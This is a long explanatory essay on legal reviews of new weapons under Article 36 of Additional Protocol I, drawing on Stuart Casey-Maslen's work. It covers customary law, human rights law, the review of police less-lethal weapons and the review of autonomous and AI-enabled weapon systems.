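# Stuart Casey-Maslen on legal reviews of new weapons and autonomous systems

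## The duty to review new weapons and the states it binds

A legal review of a new weapon is a state's assessment, before it adopts the weapon, of whether international law would forbid the weapon's use. The reviewer, usually an official or a committee in a defence ministry, has to decide whether use would be forbidden always, never or only in some situations, and if only in some, which ones. No international body licenses weapons, so the state that wants the weapon also judges it. The duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions and contains much of modern humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. More than 170 states are parties. The United States, India and Israel are not, and lawyers disagree about whether such states owe a similar duty.

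Stuart Casey-Maslen, who has written on legal reviews of new weapons, has a doctorate in humanitarian law, on landmines, and master's degrees in human rights law and forensic ballistics, according to the Geneva Academy's *Stuart Casey-Maslen* profile. He heads scientific projects at the Academy, a research institute for humanitarian and human rights law, and is a visiting professor at the University of Johannesburg. He previously worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), UN bodies and Norwegian People's Aid, according to an author note at the bookseller Akademibokhandeln. He edited *Weapons under International Human Rights Law* (2014) and, with Neil Corney and Abi Dymond-Bass, wrote its chapter on reviews, *The review of weapons under international humanitarian law and human rights law* (2014). *Hague Law Interpreted*, with Steven Haines, and a book with three co-authors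 that covers autonomous weapons both appeared in 2018. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Dr Stuart Casey-Maslen* page also lists books on disarmament law (2019, with Tobias Vestner), the law governing resort to force (2020), and the right to life and arms control law (both 2021). Volumes on counterterrorism and torture came out in 2024 and 2025. The Academy scheduled him to lead a course on advanced weapons law in June 2026, and a second edition of his co-authored commentary on the Arms Trade Treaty is due in late 2026.

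### The wording of Article 36

Article 36 is a single sentence, and much of the argument about it arises because its drafters left key terms undefined, as Buchan (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*. The ICRC tried to clarify those terms in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006), which is based on the article's text and state practice. Government experts from ten countries commented on drafts of the guide, which is not binding. The ICRC's April 2021 factsheet, *Legal Review of New Weapons*, updates the list of treaties but still refers readers to the 2006 guide.

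The duty applies in the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon. A state that designs its own missile therefore has to review whether it is lawful at the design stage, and again if the design changes. A state that buys a missile off the shelf has the same duty when it acquires it, even though it had no say in the design. The ICRC's factsheet recommends a review at the earliest possible stage, and in any case before the armed forces use the weapon. An early review is practical because a ministry that has spent ten years and a great deal of money on a weapon will be reluctant to accept a finding that it is unlawful.

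Under the ICRC guide, a weapon is new if a state is about to acquire it for the first time, even if other armies have long used it. A state buying a forty-year-old rifle design for the first time therefore still needs to review it. An old weapon also counts as new if it is modified or if the state joins a treaty that may affect the weapon's legality.

How much a weapon must change before it needs a new review is less settled. The guide mentions changes that alter a weapon's function, but it also mentions, without any threshold, weapons modified after passing review. Read literally, the second category would include a weapon that had only been repainted. Buchan would require a "material change". Under this test, defensive software that guards a state's own networks needs a new review once its developers enable it to pursue an enemy into the enemy's networks, but a drone made lighter to save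 fuel does not. British policy, which Buchan also cites, is to review a system again after any change in its use or capability. Buchan's threshold is easier to administer, though deciding whether a change is material itself requires a small legal review.

The review covers any "weapon, means or method of warfare". Means usually refers to weapons and the systems that deliver them, and methods to the ways armed forces use them. Buchan reports a widely accepted reading of a weapon as an instrument for "attacks", which the Protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary. The review also covers parts that are integral to a weapon. The Netherlands and Switzerland give the example of a targeting sensor that a state buys and installs as part of a missile system.

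Lawyers once used "means" almost as a synonym for weapons. Buchan follows a newer definition that adds equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. This would include a surveillance system that provides information for choosing targets, but not a ship's navigation aid. The definition matters for the United States, which by Buchan's account reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means and methods more generally. Buchan limits methods to settled ways of fighting, such as high-altitude bombing, and excludes the tactics soldiers choose during a particular operation.

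The words "in some or all circumstances" allow a review to end in conditional approval. A state must not field a weapon if the law would forbid every use of it, but if the law would forbid only some uses, the state can adopt the weapon with restrictions. The ICRC guide recommends writing these restrictions into the rules of engagement or operating procedures. Because almost any weapon can be used unlawfully, the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol confines the review to the weapon's "normal or expected use". This limit is sensible, but it gives some power to whoever defines the expected use. A wide-area rocket described as a weapon for open desert faces an easier review than the same rocket described as a weapon for towns.

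Finally, the reviewer must apply the Protocol and "any other rule of international law applicable" to the state. The 2021 factsheet lists human rights law and environmental law among the other rules that may be relevant. Because the applicable rules differ between states, two parties to the Protocol can reach opposite answers about the same weapon without either making a mistake. For example, a party to the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions cannot approve a cluster bomb, while a state outside that convention has to test the same bomb against the general rules. For the same reason, a state buying a weapon cannot simply adopt the seller's review.

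### The tests a reviewer applies

Reviewers start with bans on specific weapons. The ICRC guide's list includes treaties banning explosive projectiles weighing under 400 grams (the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868), bullets that expand or flatten in the body (1899), biological weapons (1972), chemical weapons (1993) and anti-personnel mines (1997). Protocols to a 1980 convention prohibit lasers designed to blind and weapons that injure mainly with fragments X-rays cannot detect. The 2021 factsheet adds the ban on cluster munitions and the 2017 treaty on nuclear weapons. These treaties bind only the states that have joined them, but some bans are also part of customary law, the unwritten law that forms when states generally follow a practice and accept it as legally required. According to the ICRC, these include the bans on poison, biological weapons, chemical weapons and expanding bullets.

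Most new weapons will clear this stage, since states do not often write a treaty about a weapon before it exists. The reviewer then turns to general rules, one of which forbids weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". This rule protects combatants, whom an enemy may lawfully kill, and requires comparing the injury with the military purpose. Once a bullet has put a soldier out of the fight, poison on it that makes the wound fatal days later adds suffering but no comparable military advantage. The rule sets no numerical limit, which is one reason the guide calls for medical evidence in the review as well as ballistic data.

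Another general rule forbids inherently indiscriminate weapons. Under the Protocol, a weapon is indiscriminate if its user cannot direct it at a specific military objective, as with a long-range rocket so inaccurate that it can only be fired at a city. It is also indiscriminate if the user can aim it but cannot limit its effects afterwards, as with a contagious disease. The Protocol also prohibits means or methods of warfare that are intended or likely to cause "widespread, long-term and severe" harm to the natural environment. The harm must meet all three criteria, so a weapon that ruins one field for a season falls far below the threshold.

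If neither a specific ban nor a general rule covers the weapon, the guide directs the reviewer to the Martens clause. This provision, which dates from 1899, keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover. The International Court of Justice has said the clause is part of customary law. A ministry lawyer would probably struggle to stop a procurement programme using the clause alone, because there is no agreed method for measuring the public conscience.

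These rules together make up weapons law, which forbids or restricts a weapon because of its nature. Targeting law governs each attack: the attacker must distinguish military from civilian targets, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage (proportionality), and must take precautions. An ordinary infantry rifle, for example, is lawful under weapons law because a soldier can aim it at one enemy combatant and its bullet does not spread or linger. If the soldier shoots a civilian with it, the soldier breaks targeting law, but the rifle remains lawful. Using expanding bullets in battle breaks weapons law because of the ammunition itself, even if every shot hits an enemy soldier.

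An Article 36 review mainly concerns weapons law, but it must also take some account of targeting law. The guide includes proportionality among the rules to consider, but notes that commanders typically apply it in the field, case by case. A reviewer can still assess in advance whether the weapon can be used lawfully in foreseeable conditions. The guide's example is a weapon with a very wide destructive radius, which would be difficult to use lawfully against military targets in a populated area. A reviewer could approve it on the condition that it not be used in such areas.

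### States outside the Protocol

The United States and India are not parties to the treaty that contains Article 36, so they have a matching duty only if it exists in customary law or follows from another of their obligations. Customary law depends on a general practice among states and their belief that the law requires it (*opinio juris*).

The argument from practice faces a problem known as the Baxter paradox, which Buchan discusses. When nearly every state has joined a treaty, the parties' conduct shows only that they are following the treaty, and few states remain outside it whose conduct could be evidence of custom. International courts have sometimes answered that very wide and representative membership is itself evidence of custom, and this reasoning is stronger when successive treaties repeat a rule. Buchan therefore gives weight to the Protocol's 170-odd parties and to the St Petersburg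 Declaration, where Buchan finds an earlier version of the review obligation.

The Declaration is weaker support than that suggests. In the passage that Lawand and colleagues reproduce, the parties reserve the right "to come hereafter to an understanding" when someone makes a precise proposal about future improvements in weapons. They promise to talk to one another, but the passage does not require any state to examine its own weapons.

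Buchan raises two further difficulties. First, fewer than twenty countries are known to conduct reviews, and it is odd to infer a universal rule from a treaty obligation that most parties appear to neglect. Some reviews may be secret, but practice that other states cannot see is weak evidence of custom. Second, the conduct of states outside the treaty matters most here, because the treaty cannot explain it. Buchan identifies only two such states that conduct reviews, the United States and Israel, and neither accepts a legal duty to do so. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel praises reviews as the best way for a state to keep to lawful weapons, but says that Article 36 does not bind it.

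States' collective statements do not show that they believe the law requires reviews, either. A Red Cross conference in 1999 "encouraged" states to set up review procedures, and in 2001 the parties to the 1980 convention on conventional weapons "urged" those without reviews to begin them. Diplomats do not normally urge one another to do what they all think the law already requires. The campaign group Article 36 (2016), named after the provision, reported that "some participants" in UN talks on autonomous weapons called reviews "arguably" a customary obligation on all states, which shows limited and tentative support for the idea.

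The ICRC guide reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. Lawand and colleagues start from the premise that every state is prohibited from using illegal weapons and from using lawful weapons illegally. They reason that a state faithfully applying these obligations would need to make sure that the weapons it buys will not violate them, so the requirement to review weapons systematically "arguably" applies to all states. They cite as support Sweden and the United States, which set up formal reviews in 1974, three years before the Protocol existed.

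The first premise is beyond dispute, and the American example shows that a state can see the need for reviews without any treaty. But the example also weakens the conclusion, because the United States, which began its reviews so early, denies that the law required them. The reasoning also has a gap. A duty not to use unlawful weapons makes reviews prudent, but a state that never reviewed its weapons and bought only lawful ones would not have broken that duty.

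To close the gap, a more recent version of the argument relies on a duty to act in advance. Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for humanitarian law, as does customary law. The ICRC said in 2019, and repeats in its 2021 factsheet, that the requirement to review weapons also follows from this obligation. Buchan partly agrees. A state that must ensure respect for the law has to prevent its forces from fielding weapons that would always violate it and restrict those that would sometimes do so, and in Buchan's view it can do neither without a review. This duty is narrower than the one in Article 36. It requires a review before a weapon is fielded rather than from the first study, and the review covers only humanitarian law rather than every rule that binds the state.

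In *International Law and Weapons Review*, Jevglevskaja rejects even the narrower duty. The book's chapter on the question, *Weapons Review Obligation under Customary International Law* (2021), finds no "extensive and virtually uniform" practice of reviewing weapons at the earliest stage of acquisition as a matter of law. It also finds too little practice and too little sense of obligation to establish a customary duty to review weapons before fielding them. Other specialists agree with Buchan. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium*, a series from the military academy at West Point, cites the weapons lawyer William Boothby and a manual on air and missile warfare in support of a limited customary duty. It counts the United States, which calls reviews a "best practice", among the doubters.

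The doubters have the stronger case on whether customary law contains a rule identical to Article 36. Buchan does not quite reject such a rule, but the two difficulties Buchan raises are serious, and nobody in this debate has produced the state practice that would remove them. The case for the narrower duty is harder to decide, and the disagreement there is mostly about method. If a duty to review needs its own record of practice, Jevglevskaja is right, because the record is thin. If it is enough that states have accepted a general duty to ensure respect, and cannot perform it without first examining their weapons, the shortage of reviews is evidence that states are neglecting a duty to review rather than that they have none. Buchan's reasoning on this point is attractive, but Buchan still has to explain why the duty requires a legal review and not just some form of care.

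The openly available material on Casey-Maslen's main works does not show his position on the duty to review new weapons. *Hague Law Interpreted*, the 2014 chapter and the 2021 book on arms control are all behind paywalls. The International Law Association's *New Publication* notice for *Hague Law Interpreted* describes the general formulation of the rules on hostilities as largely uncontroversial, but that does not establish his view on a duty to review weapons.

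The dispute makes little day-to-day difference to the United States, whose policy already requires reviews, although a government can change a policy more easily than it can escape a legal duty. The dispute matters more for India, which is not one of the two non-parties that Buchan identifies as reviewing their weapons. If Buchan is right, India must check a new weapon against humanitarian law before its forces receive it. Jevglevskaja's view is that customary law imposes no such duty, so India would breach the law only if it used an unlawful weapon or used a lawful one unlawfully.

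## How far human rights law widens the review

A review under Article 36 extends beyond humanitarian law, but even specialists are unsure how much human rights law adds to it in practice. At UN talks on autonomous weapons in April 2015, the campaign group Article 36 told speakers it did not understand what role they envisaged for human rights law in the review criteria, and asked them to explain.

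*The review of weapons under international humanitarian law and human rights law*, a 37-page chapter by Casey-Maslen, Corney and Dymond-Bass, treats military and police weapons separately. The military subjects include explosive weapons in Chechnya and dazzling lasers, and the police subjects include risk to life, ill-treatment, protest and health. This list does not show what the authors concluded, but treaties, court judgments and UN documents are enough to make and test the case for a wider review.

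### Military weapons

Casey-Maslen argues that a reviewer under Article 36 must consider whether using the weapon would break any human rights treaty the state has ratified. His reasons are that the rules the reviewer must apply include these treaties, and that the treaties continue to apply in armed conflict.

Human rights law can be relevant to a weapons review even though human rights treaties say almost nothing about weapons. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), the main global treaty on the right to life, forbids arbitrary killing and cruel treatment without naming any device. The rule against excessive civilian harm does not name a device either, yet reviewers take it into account when they ask whether some uses of a weapon would be unlawful. Because the treaties say so little about weapons, human rights law will usually lead to restrictions on a weapon's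 use and only rarely to its rejection.

The treaties are good evidence that the right to life continues in wartime. The Covenant lets governments suspend some rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but the right to life is not one of them. The European Convention on Human Rights allows a state in such an emergency to depart from the right to life only for deaths from "lawful acts of war". That exception would be pointless if the right lapsed when war began.

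The harder objection concerns combat, where a soldier may shoot an enemy soldier who is asleep. A police officer may shoot to kill only when nothing else will save a life. If that rule applied in full on the battlefield, an ordinary infantry rifle would fail its review for most of its military uses. Lawyers avoid this result with the maxim *lex specialis*, under which the more specific rule governs. In its strong form, the maxim means that humanitarian law displaces human rights law in hostilities, and the reviewer can ignore the Covenant. In a weaker form, the right to life stays in force but humanitarian law determines which killings violate it.

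The International Court of Justice adopted the weaker form in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, did the same in General Comment 36 (2018), its interpretation of the right to life. The Committee calls the two bodies of law "complementary, not mutually exclusive", and considers that lethal force is generally not arbitrary if it complies with humanitarian law. Even Human Rights Watch, which argues that autonomous weapons would violate the right to life, accepts that distinction and proportionality can determine what counts as arbitrary in armed conflict.

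With this reply the argument holds, but its conclusion matters much less. If humanitarian law supplies the test, a reviewer who has already applied it will mostly get the same answer under the right to life. Human rights law adds to the review mainly outside combat, when soldiers guard prisoners, run checkpoints or keep order in occupied towns, because stricter rules on force can then apply to the weapons they carry. The Committee also wants states to disclose, in general, whether they considered less harmful alternatives before using lethal force, and a ministry will find that easier if its reviewer compared the alternatives before it bought the weapon.

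Human rights treaties protect people within a state's territory or jurisdiction, but armies often buy weapons to use abroad. The Committee extends the Covenant to people outside a state's control if the state's military activities affect their right to life in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". The United States has long maintained that the Covenant does not apply to its conduct abroad, so an American reviewer would probably assume that it does not cover a missile meant for foreign targets. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2021 that the active fighting between Russia and Georgia in 2008 fell outside Russia's jurisdiction, but in 2025 it held that Russia did have jurisdiction over people affected by its attacks in Ukraine. A European reviewer would therefore be unwise to assume that such a missile is beyond the Convention's reach.

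The Chechen example avoids the problem because Russia was using the weapons on its own territory. The chapter discusses Grozny and the village of Kogi. *Isayeva v. Russia* (2005), which bears directly on the choice of weapon, concerned an attack on another village, Katyr-Yurt. In February 2000, Russian aircraft dropped heavy unguided bombs with a damage radius of more than a kilometre on the village while fighters and civilians were there. Russia had declared neither martial law nor a state of emergency, so the European Court applied the ordinary peacetime standard. It accepted that the fighters' presence might justify lethal force, but found that using such bombs in a populated area before civilians had left was incompatible with the caution it expected from a law enforcement body.

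The attack would probably have breached humanitarian law too. A reviewer applying only humanitarian law might approve the bomb and leave the decision about villages to commanders, but the judgment is a reason to make the approval restrict the bomb's use in operations at home. This restriction is an inference from the case, since the Court did not find the bomb itself unlawful and did not discuss weapons reviews. The inference seems fair if the government expects to fight insurgents on its own soil.

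Human rights law may add more to the review of dazzling lasers, because humanitarian law leaves a gap there. The treaty ban on blinding lasers does not cover a device designed to dazzle a driver for a few seconds at a checkpoint, even if it can damage an eye at close range. The 1966 International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises a right to the highest attainable standard of health. A reviewer who applied it would want medical evidence about the beam's effects at ten metres as well as at two hundred, and might require a minimum distance or an automatic cut-off.

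The right to health is a fairly weak ground for rejecting a weapon. States undertake to realise it progressively and within their resources, which leaves a ministry more room for argument than the ban on cruel treatment does. It also binds only states that have accepted it. The United States, for example, signed the 1966 covenant on economic and social rights but never ratified it.

### Why police weapons need another legal basis

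Because Article 36 is about "warfare", an interior ministry buying pepper spray for the police has no duty under it. Buchan notes that the article is one of the few rules of humanitarian law that apply in peacetime as well as in war, but this means only that a defence ministry must review its missiles before a war starts.

The police also cannot simply adopt the result of a military review. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids tear gas as a method of warfare but permits it for law enforcement, including riot control, so a military reviewer must reject it for battle even though a police reviewer may be able to approve it. A military reviewer may be able to approve high-explosive shells, but a police reviewer would have to reject them.

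Reviews of police weapons have to be based on human rights law, above all the right to life. In *Police use of force*, a chapter written in memory of the former UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns, Casey-Maslen sets out five principles that govern how police use force: legality, necessity, proportionality, precaution and accountability. Necessity limits officers to the minimum force that will achieve a legitimate aim. Proportionality caps the force they may use, even when achieving that aim would take more. If the only way to stop an unarmed thief is to shoot, the police have to let the thief escape. Casey-Maslen stresses that proportionality in war is a different idea.

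Precaution matters most for a weapons review because it applies before anyone uses force. It entered the law on the right to life with the European Court's 1995 judgment in *McCann*. British security forces had identified three members of the Irish Republican Army who planned a bombing in Gibraltar. The authorities watched them enter the territory without arresting them, and soldiers then shot them dead. The Court examined the planning of the operation as well as the shooting, and asked whether the authorities had minimised the need for lethal force. In 2015 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, in a text whose drafting Heyns led, included "the provision of appropriate equipment and training" among the precautions a state must take.

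That comes close to a duty to review, because a police force that must issue appropriate equipment has to find out whether its equipment is appropriate. Lawand and colleagues draw a similar inference for military weapons, but the inference is stronger here because human rights law already recognises a duty to prepare. It does not establish who should carry out the review or how thorough it must be.

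The UN's 1990 *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* are more specific. They encourage states to develop "non-lethal incapacitating weapons" so that police will fire guns less often, and call for careful evaluation of these weapons to reduce the danger to people who are not involved. A UN crime congress adopted the principles and the General Assembly welcomed them without a vote, but they are not a treaty. Casey-Maslen points out that they came without any dedicated international standards for the evaluation. For thirty years, a police force could therefore claim to have carefully evaluated an electric shock weapon when it had only read the manufacturer's sales material.

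### The 2020 guidance on less-lethal weapons

The United Nations' *Guidance on less-lethal weapons in law enforcement* (2020) sets out those standards. It defines a less-lethal weapon as one with a lower risk of death or serious injury than a firearm "in the course of expected or reasonably foreseen use". UN experts now tend to avoid the older term "non-lethal", because any weapon can kill in some circumstances.

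According to Casey-Maslen, the guidance calls on states to conduct a legal review before buying such a weapon and to ask whether any rule of international or domestic law, in particular human rights law, would prohibit it in any circumstances. This is close to the Article 36 test but adds domestic law. The guidance is also more detailed about evidence. Testing should be independent of the manufacturer, draw on legal, technical, medical and scientific expertise, and cover "all reasonably likely or expected" uses. A use can be reasonably likely without being normal, so this wording gives a buyer less room to exclude predictable misuse than the ICRC's "normal or expected use" does.

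A laboratory test of the chemical in tear gas would miss most of the danger, much of which comes from how people move. Gas that lands behind a violent group may drive it towards the police, and gas in an enclosed space may start a stampede. In a prison cell without ventilation, the gas can suffocate people, and a canister that hits someone in the head can kill before the gas has any effect. The guidance gives similar detail on batons, pepper spray, electric shock weapons, water cannon and several other types of weapon. It rules out spiked batons, lasers designed to blind permanently and directed energy weapons liable to cause serious injury.

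Casey-Maslen's part in the guidance is unclear. He credits Heyns with convening and leading the expert meetings, which the Geneva Academy hosted over a year with Swiss support, and mentions no role of his own. The Geneva Academy's *United Nations Human Rights Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* page attributes the research and consultations to the Academy and the University of Pretoria. Casey-Maslen has held posts at both, so he may have been involved, but this does not show that he drafted the text. He does say that he founded a related website with Heyns and Thomas Probert, which uses a traffic-light system to grade every state's law on police use of force.

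The guidance does not bind states, but it has had some influence. In July 2021 the UN Human Rights Council recommended that states bring their laws on police use of force into line with international standards, including the guidance. The *less lethal weapons* page of ICLA, an international law institute at Pretoria, lists a South African High Court judgment about a civilian killed by security forces among the uses of the guidance.

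### Rubber bullets as an example

Suppose a police force wants a launcher that fires rubber bullets, for use against people throwing petrol bombs. The 2014 chapter's list of subjects for police weapons begins with accuracy, precision and reliability. A launcher is accurate if its shots centre on the point of aim, and precise if they land close together. If the rounds land within ten centimetres of the aim point at twenty metres, but only within sixty centimetres at fifty metres, an officer who aims at a thrower's waist from the longer distance may hit the thrower's face or a bystander. A launcher is reliable if it performs consistently from one round to the next. This matters because a cartridge with too much propellant can break a bone when the maker said the round would only bruise.

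The reviewer needs those measurements to assess the risk to life. A soft round might pose a clearly lower risk than a firearm at up to thirty metres, with no good evidence for longer distances. A metal ball with a thin rubber coating might fail the review at any useful range, however it is marketed. The reviewer would also need medical evidence on non-fatal injuries, such as the loss of an eye, and on the effects on children, who may well be in a crowd.

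Whether using a weapon amounts to ill-treatment depends more on the setting. Firing at someone who is about to throw a petrol bomb has a legitimate purpose, but firing at a restrained prisoner only causes pain. The reviewer could therefore exclude use against restrained people. An electric shock belt worn by prisoners would do worse on this test, since the wearer is already in custody when someone presses the button.

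The last issue is the effect on protest. People standing near the thrower may be demonstrating peacefully, and a launcher that cannot reliably hit one person puts them at risk for something they did not do. The reviewer would probably approve the launcher only on certain conditions: a maximum range, a low point of aim, use only against individuals who threaten serious injury, and no use simply to disperse a crowd. If the force cannot train its officers to keep to those conditions, the reviewer should advise against the purchase, because officers would then be reasonably likely to break them.

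### General Comment 36

The Human Rights Committee's general comment covers both military and police weapons. Under paragraph 65, states that study, develop, acquire or adopt weapons "must always consider their impact on the right to life". The paragraph borrows much of its wording from Article 36, which it cites in a footnote, but it drops the word "new" and adds the deployment, use, sale and purchase of existing weapons. A police force's weapons are therefore not exempt because it has owned them for years, and an exporter has to consider the people its customers may shoot. However, the duty is weaker than under Article 36, which requires a state to reach a finding, because a state can "consider" an impact and still proceed.

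The paragraph matters to the dispute about states outside the Protocol because the United States, India and Israel are parties to the Covenant. If the Committee is right, they already have a treaty duty to consider how their weapons will affect the right to life, whatever customary law requires. They can answer that general comments are not binding. The International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations and Physicians for Human Rights call such comments a treaty body's "authoritative interpretation", which gives them weight, but the Covenant does not oblige its parties to accept the Committee's reading.

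Paragraph 65 also covers autonomous weapon systems, which it describes as "lacking in human compassion and judgment". The Committee says they raise difficult legal and ethical questions, including who is legally responsible for their use. It concludes that states should not develop them and put them into operation, in war or in peace, until it is clear that their use conforms with the right to life and other relevant law. A footnote cites a 2013 report by Heyns, who joined the Committee in 2017. Casey-Maslen uses General Comment 36 in *Police use of force* for its rules on imminent threats, the planning of police operations and the investigation of deaths. He does not discuss paragraph 65 there, so his use of the General Comment does not show that he shares the Committee's view on autonomous weapons.

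When a review is inconclusive, Article 36 allows a state that has looked properly and found no prohibition to go ahead, whereas the Committee's paragraph 65 counts unresolved doubt against an autonomous system. However, the Committee wrote "should" here, after using "must" for the general duty to consider the right to life. Its phrase "developed and put into operation" is also ambiguous. If it prohibited development even without deployment, nobody could build the prototype needed to show that the system complies. The more sensible reading is that a state may develop and test a system but not field it until the doubt is resolved. The paragraph does not specify who must resolve it or what evidence would be enough.

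## Reviewing autonomous and AI-enabled systems

### Casey-Maslen on drones and autonomy

Casey-Maslen wrote five of the eight chapters in *Drones and other unmanned weapons systems under international law* (Casey-Maslen, Homayounnejad and colleagues, 2018), including those on law enforcement, the right to life, and autonomous weapons under international criminal law. Maziar Homayounnejad wrote the chapter on ensuring that fully autonomous weapons comply with the rule of distinction, and Nathalie Weizmann wrote the one on armed drones and the law of armed conflict. Anyone who cites the book on whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian is therefore probably citing Homayounnejad, although Casey-Maslen is listed first.

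Casey-Maslen had written about drones and legal reviews earlier, in *Pandora's box?* (2012), an article for the ICRC's journal. He called the delivery of missiles by pilotless aircraft, with operators thousands of miles away, a new method of warfare that states should already have put through "rigorous scrutiny". Missiles and aircraft were both old, so a review of the hardware alone could have missed the change in method. More than seventy states reportedly had drones by then, and none had published a legal analysis of armed ones.

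In the article, he also wrote that the general duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law should "arguably" lead every state, including those outside the Protocol, to carry out such reviews. He was surprised that the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law had not listed Article 36, because he found it hard to see how a state could respect the customary ban on indiscriminate weapons without first analysing what its weapons do. His position is closer to Buchan's than to Jevglevskaja's, though he did not develop the argument in detail.

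Fully autonomous drones worried Casey-Maslen more than remotely piloted ones. He asked whether the manufacturer or the programmer would be responsible for an unlawful killing, and wrote that there were "far more questions than answers". He then joined the research team for the Geneva Academy's project *Armed Drones and Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Law*, which ended in 2015. Its Briefing No. 8 (2014) examines the duty to review autonomous weapons, but Weizmann wrote that analysis, with Milena Costas Trascasas listed as co-author.

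Casey-Maslen returned to the subject with Heyns in *Autonomous Use of Force* (2021), a chapter on the right to life in war and policing. According to the publisher's summary, they consider whether anyone can be certain that autonomous force in hostilities is "unequivocally negative" for that right. That leaves open whether such weapons might sometimes save lives in war, but the summary does not include their answer.

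### What the machine takes over from the commander

An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) distinguish fully autonomous systems from older kinds of weapon. With a fire-and-forget missile, the pilot picks the target and the missile attacks it unaided. The Patriot air defence system can select and attack incoming missiles itself, but an operator watches and can intervene. A fully autonomous weapon needs no such operator, although a person still sets its parameters and decides where to use it.

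The decision left to the officer is much less specific than it is with artillery. An artillery officer who shells a tank has judged that the tank is a lawful target at that moment, so the reviewer who approved the shell years earlier did not have to. An officer who releases an autonomous munition over a valley chooses only the valley and the hour. The software selects the vehicle to attack, using criteria that engineers wrote or trained before anyone knew where the munition would be used. Unless the review covers those criteria, perhaps no lawyer will examine them before the attack.

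The criteria are hard to write because targeting law depends so much on context. In Buchan's example, a soldier who fires blindly into woodland after hearing a rustle is likely to be carrying out an indiscriminate attack. If intelligence reports had warned of an enemy attack from that wood, the same shot would probably be lawful. A weapon that sensed only movement in the trees would respond the same way in both cases.

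Machine learning also makes test results harder to rely on, because developers cannot always explain why a neural network behaves as it does. A good record at separating combatants from civilians may be, in Buchan's words, "more luck than judgement". If every tank in the test images stood on sand and every lorry on tarmac, for example, the network could score perfectly by recognising sand. Training data may also leave out conditions the system will meet in the field, and an enemy may exploit the system's weaknesses, for instance by altering a school bus so that the system mistakes it for a military transport.

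Hagström, a speaker at a session covered in Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies*, said that an autonomous system soon becomes unpredictable outside its "design space", the context its designers intended. Hagström considered perfect predictability impossible and stressed extensive testing and competent operators. According to Buchan, technical experts must satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may confine the system to defensive use or stable environments, or require direct human control throughout. If no such measure is possible or adequate, the reviewer may have to reject the system.

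Schmitt and Thurnher expect armed forces to want autonomy because an enemy can jam the link to an operator, and because combat may become too fast for people to follow. Requiring direct human control would remove both advantages, so a ministry will be tempted to argue for a weaker condition.

### Bringing targeting law into the review

The weapons-law scholar Damian Copeland proposes a "functional" review. According to the publisher's notice in ESIL's *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, it applies weapons law together with the targeting rules that apply to the system's autonomous functions. The scope of the review therefore depends on what the system does. If an aircraft flies itself to a target that an officer has chosen, the reviewer can largely apply weapons law alone. If the aircraft also chooses the target, the reviewer must ask whether it can distinguish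 lawful targets from unlawful ones. If it also chose when to attack and which warhead to use, the reviewer would have to consider proportionality and precautions as well.

Dustin Lewis, writing on the ICRC's blog in 2019, listed sixteen matters that a reviewer of AI might consider, without claiming that the law requires all of them. One is "normative inversion", in which a badly designed system might treat anyone as a lawful target until something showed otherwise, whereas humanitarian law presumes that people are civilians. A reviewer can test for this by giving the system ambiguous cases and seeing what it does by default.

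A reader who commented on the post described how a ministry might decide which rules apply to the weapon's functions, set a standard of compliance, and test the weapon in a range of operating environments. The commenter expected setting the standard to be the difficult part. The standard could require the machine to identify targets as well as a person who does everything feasible, or better. Article 36 does not specify which standard to use, and a state that matched its machines to poorly trained soldiers would be setting a very low one.

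Copeland's approach looks better suited to distinction than to proportionality. Testers can count how often a system mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, but they cannot measure in advance how much a bridge will matter to a later offensive. The reviewer may have to restrict the weapon to places where civilians are unlikely to be, so that it seldom has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

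Buchan would leave more of the work with commanders but have the reviewer prepare them for it. Buchan calls the review "dyadic", a two-way process in which the reviewer also gives guidance on lawful use. In one example, an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun distinguishes well between combatants and civilians at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer turns those results into a checklist for the commander. Australia's review guide already allows reviewers to find a weapon "generally lawful" subject to stated "employment considerations".

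This is more useful than a bare approval, but in Buchan's account most of the information goes from the reviewer to the commander. A checklist based on tests in dry weather will stay wrong if nobody tells the reviewer that the vehicle also fails in dust. Participants at a 2023 expert meeting that Buchan cites saw part of this problem and wanted users and their legal advisers to know the conditions under which a weapon had passed review, partly so that they could recognise when it needed another one. Commanders also need a way to stop the vehicle, since rain can begin after it has set off.

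Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, argue that humanitarian law can already control autonomous weapons and that a ban would be unjustified. Some conceivable systems would be unlawful in themselves under customary law, and the law would severely limit the use of others. They add that a ban could rule out weapons that would harm fewer civilians than existing ones. Their legal claim is fairly persuasive, because a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets is unlawful whether a person or a program aims it.

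They also called a ban premature because no fully autonomous weapon had moved beyond the design stage. That reason is now dated. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) counts systems already deployed as autonomous weapons and reports that the US Marine Corps selected one called Bullfrog in July 2026. Bullfrog tracks drones and automatically aims guns at them, so it is closer to the defensive systems that Schmitt and Thurnher set apart than to a weapon that seeks out people.

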